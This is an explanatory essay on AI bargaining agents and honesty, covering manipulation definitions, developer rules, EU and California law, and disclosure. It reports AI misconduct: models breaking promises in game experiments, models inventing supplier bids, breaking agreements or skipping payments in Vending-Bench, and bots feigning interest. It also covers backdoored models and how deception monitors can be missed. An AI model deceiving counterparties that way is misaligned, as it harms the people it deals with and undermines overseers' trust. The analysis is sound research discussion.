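The agent buying the bicycle deceived nobody, so a penalty for deception would not have stopped it. A designer would need a definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues discuss four elements such a definition might include, all difficult to apply to bargaining.

| Element | Meaning | Difficulty in bargaining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive | Influencing the person increases the system's reward | This is always true, because the reward depends on the person's agreement |
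| Intent | The system reasons or plans how its behaviour will serve an objective | Researchers don't agree on how to measure it |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them | People know that a buyer wants a low price but may not know its methods |
| Harm | The person is worse off than they would have been without the influence | The answer depends on what would have happened instead |

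The bicycle seller is $135 worse off than if the agent had paid his asking price, but he may be better off than if he had not sold the bicycle. Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing which comparison to use involves value judgements. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but then a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn would count as manipulative.

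Designers can make manipulation less likely even without a settled definition of it. Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, so changing the reward should help even if nobody can measure the result exactly. A shop could, for example, reward its agent for sales that customers still approve of a month later. This would discourage tricks that customers eventually notice, but not the one used on the bicycle seller, who might never find out.

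### What developers' rules say about bargaining

Developers of general-purpose models also write rules for them in ordinary language. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses the document in training. Anthropic's PDF edition is dated January 2026.

When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. It should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone", though it may withhold information. Askell and Carlsmith rule out even white lies, which is a higher standard than many people follow. They also rule out creating false impressions through actions, selective emphasis or technically true statements.

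These rules would forbid inventing a rival bidder or feigning interest as Facebook's 2017 bots did. They seem to allow a low opening offer, since making one is not a claim about the buyer's limit. It is less clear whether they would forbid the silences in the bicycle example. Claude should not use persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, but waiting a day to reply may not count as a persuasion technique.

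Claude should also never deceive users into thinking it is human or deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks. A business that deploys Claude can give it another name and personality but can't remove this protection. The rule doesn't require Claude to announce that it is an AI at the start of every conversation. It also refers to users, and when Claude negotiates for a buyer, the seller is not its user. The general rule against deceiving anyone should still protect the seller.

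OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the company's models should help users make their own decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a commitment to optimize answers for the user's benefit rather than revenue. These principles protect the user. They would count against a shopping assistant that secretly favoured profitable products, but they don't settle what a buyer's agent may tell a seller. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* also covers attempts by third parties to mislead the model, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website.

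Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that written rules don't guarantee behaviour. According to news reports, Claude Opus 5, which came out months after the January edition, invented supplier bids and broke agreements in Vending-Bench. It may have treated the simulation as a game. Askell and Carlsmith count false statements in role-play as lies unless both speakers know that the statements aren't sincere.

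### How often models break promises

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues measured how often language models break promises. They tested nine models in six games for groups of three to five players. They told each model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. The other players existed only in the prompt. Nobody would punish a broken promise, and the model was instructed to maximize its payout.

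In one of the games, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. If three players all promise five tokens and keep their promises, each ends up with 7.5. If one of them breaks the promise and contributes nothing, that player ends up with 10 and the other two with 5 each.

| Model | Promises broken across all games | Promises broken in the token game with three players |
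| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 83% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 36% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% |

The average across all games was 56.6%, but the token game is easier to interpret. With three players, each token in the pool returns only half a token to the player who contributed it. A player interested only in its own payout will therefore contribute nothing, breaking every promise except a promise of zero. If the six possible promises come up equally often, it will break five in six, or 83%. Four models matched this figure, which suggests that their promises had no influence on their choices.

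The overall average also includes broken promises that hurt nobody. In another game, effort costs money and the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. If one player promises the maximum effort of 5 and another announces zero, the first player would lose $10 by keeping the promise, and the group would gain nothing. Models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when they could profit without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when they could profit at the group's expense. The second figure is more relevant to exploitation.

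Qwen3-30B's low rate may be due more to weak calculation than to reliability. In the three-player effort game, it missed about 97% of its chances to help itself without hurting anyone.

The experiment probably overstates how often these models would break promises in ordinary use, because the models didn't choose their promises and the prompt told them to maximize their payout. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break its own. That is plausible, but a model might choose promises that it would keep. The experiment also didn't compare the models with people.

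In most cases, the model's explanation didn't mention that it was breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that the model pursues payoffs without reflection, rather than that it deceives deliberately. This evidence is limited because the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", and a model may leave out something that affected its choice. Either way, a monitor that looks for an explicit plan to deceive would miss many of these broken promises. Comparing each promise with the action that follows would be more reliable, at least where software can check both.

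### The cost of disclosure

Cicero's developers expected people to treat a player differently if they knew it was a program, and an experiment published by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in 2019 supports this. Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* describes a game like the repeated prisoner's dilemma that people played with each other or with a bot.

The bot got more cooperation than people did when it posed as a person, but less when it played openly as a bot, even though its strategy was better for both players. In each condition, at least 150 people each played 50 rounds against the bot, so they had time to learn how it behaved. In another experiment, the researchers told players that people did better if they treated the bot as human, but this had no effect.

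In this game, disclosing that a player was an AI left both sides worse off. People in the Osaka bargaining experiment also offered slightly less when they knew they were bargaining with an AI.

The best argument for disclosure is that people can't tell a helpful bot from a harmful one early on. In the trust game, the profit-seeking adversary and the fairness-seeking one both started generously. If passing as human increases cooperation, it helps both kinds of bot, and only the designer knows which kind it is. Disclosure lets people be cautious, though some will be more cautious than necessary. It also protects trust between people. If undisclosed bots became common, anyone negotiating online would have reason to suspect that a human partner was a machine.

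The experimenters suggested asking the public for general consent to occasional deception about a bot's identity, because asking before each conversation would spoil the effect. Players in AlphaStar's online matches gave a limited form of this consent, agreeing that they might face the program without knowing when. That seems reasonable for a video game that people choose to play, but it is much harder to justify for customer service or a salary negotiation, where people may have no realistic way to refuse. Virginia Dignum of Umeå University, who was not involved in the study, thinks people should at least be able to find out afterwards.

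People can know that they are dealing with a machine without knowing what it is trying to achieve. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes a test of more specific disclosure, an interface that shows users a chatbot's manipulative tactics. The test measures whether the interface changes how far a chatbot with a hidden objective shifts people's beliefs. With a similar warning, the bicycle seller could have known that the agent was waiting for him to lower his price.

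### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The first ban applies only if the system also appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

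The word "purposefully" raises the question of what a machine's purpose is. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which predates the final text, proposes looking for a systematic pattern of manipulation that serves some outcome, rather than an accident. On this reading, a bot that learned to feign interest because doing so earned rewards could be manipulating people purposefully even if no engineer wanted it to.

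Ordinary hard bargaining almost certainly falls outside Article 5. A loss of $135 on a bicycle is unlikely to count as significant harm, and a habit of cutting prices too soon is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves manipulative if they comply with other laws. The ban is much more likely to apply to an agent that invents rival bids to sell overpriced homes to people in financial trouble. The Act also exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, as Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) point out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*.

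Article 50 covers more bargaining agents and, under the Act's timetable, has applied since 2 August 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover. A shop's haggling agent would have to meet the disclosure requirement, but Article 50 doesn't limit how hard it can bargain.

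California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about the fact that it is a bot, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear disclosure is enough to avoid liability, so the law wouldn't apply to the agent in the bicycle example, which said at the start that it was an AI.

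General laws against fraud and misleading sales practices can cover some lies that these rules miss, such as an invented quote, but a case may be difficult to prove. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argues that companies using personalized marketing may create too many different messages to monitor or recover. Courts also often ask how a reasonable person would have responded, which is a poor test for a message aimed at one person at a particular moment. Bargaining agents have a different conversation with every customer, so requiring companies to keep transcripts would make these laws easier to enforce.

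### Keeping a secret without lying

An honest agent still has to protect the person it represents, and a seller who knows the most a buyer will pay can hold out for nearly that much. The agent can protect the buyer without lying by declining to name that limit, which Askell and Carlsmith's rules allow.

An honest buying agent has to be consistent about which questions it refuses to answer. Suppose the seller asks whether the buyer can go above $80. An agent with a limit of $75 could truthfully say no. But if the agent refuses to answer only when its limit is above $80, the refusal reveals that it can pay more. The agent therefore has to refuse in both cases, even when a truthful answer would help it. Its developers could publish this policy so that sellers know a refusal reveals nothing about the agent's limit.

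The case for allowing deception is strongest where everyone has agreed to it. In the one-bet poker game, a bettor who never bluffs wins an average of half a pot per hand once the caller knows this, compared with three quarters of a pot at equilibrium. A program that couldn't bluff would play badly, and this wouldn't protect its opponents from anything they object to, because they accept bluffing when they sit down to play.

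The usual reply is that habits learned in games may carry over into other settings. This is not a concern for a program like Pluribus, which can only make poker moves, but a language model may use the same network to play poker and to run a shop. Askell and Carlsmith write that training Claude in even quite narrow behaviour often broadly affects how it understands itself. They offer this as Anthropic's present understanding and give no measurements. Their explanation also suggests that the effect may depend on what the model learns about the reason for a behaviour, so training that presents bluffing as part of an agreed game might do less damage than training that rewards it without explanation.

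Starace and colleagues argue, from a review of 18 papers, that people could reuse methods for building trust and manipulating beliefs in games to commit fraud and identity theft. The review doesn't show that a model trained to bluff becomes dishonest elsewhere. It also cites experiments in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave deceptively when a particular trigger appeared, then failed to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. These experiments show that deceptive habits can be hard to undo, but not that they spread to other situations, because the behaviour depended on the trigger.

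A more direct test would be to train copies of one model to play a bluffing game, telling only some of them that all the players had agreed to the bluffing, and then compare how honest the copies are when selling to customers. Even if the explanation kept the bluffing within the game, the model would still have to recognize when it was in a game. Fable 5 skipped a payment in Vending-Bench because it had concluded that the business was simulated. A model that reached the same conclusion about a real shop could lie to customers who had not agreed to any bluffing, so permission to bluff should depend on the players' actual agreement rather than the model's guess.
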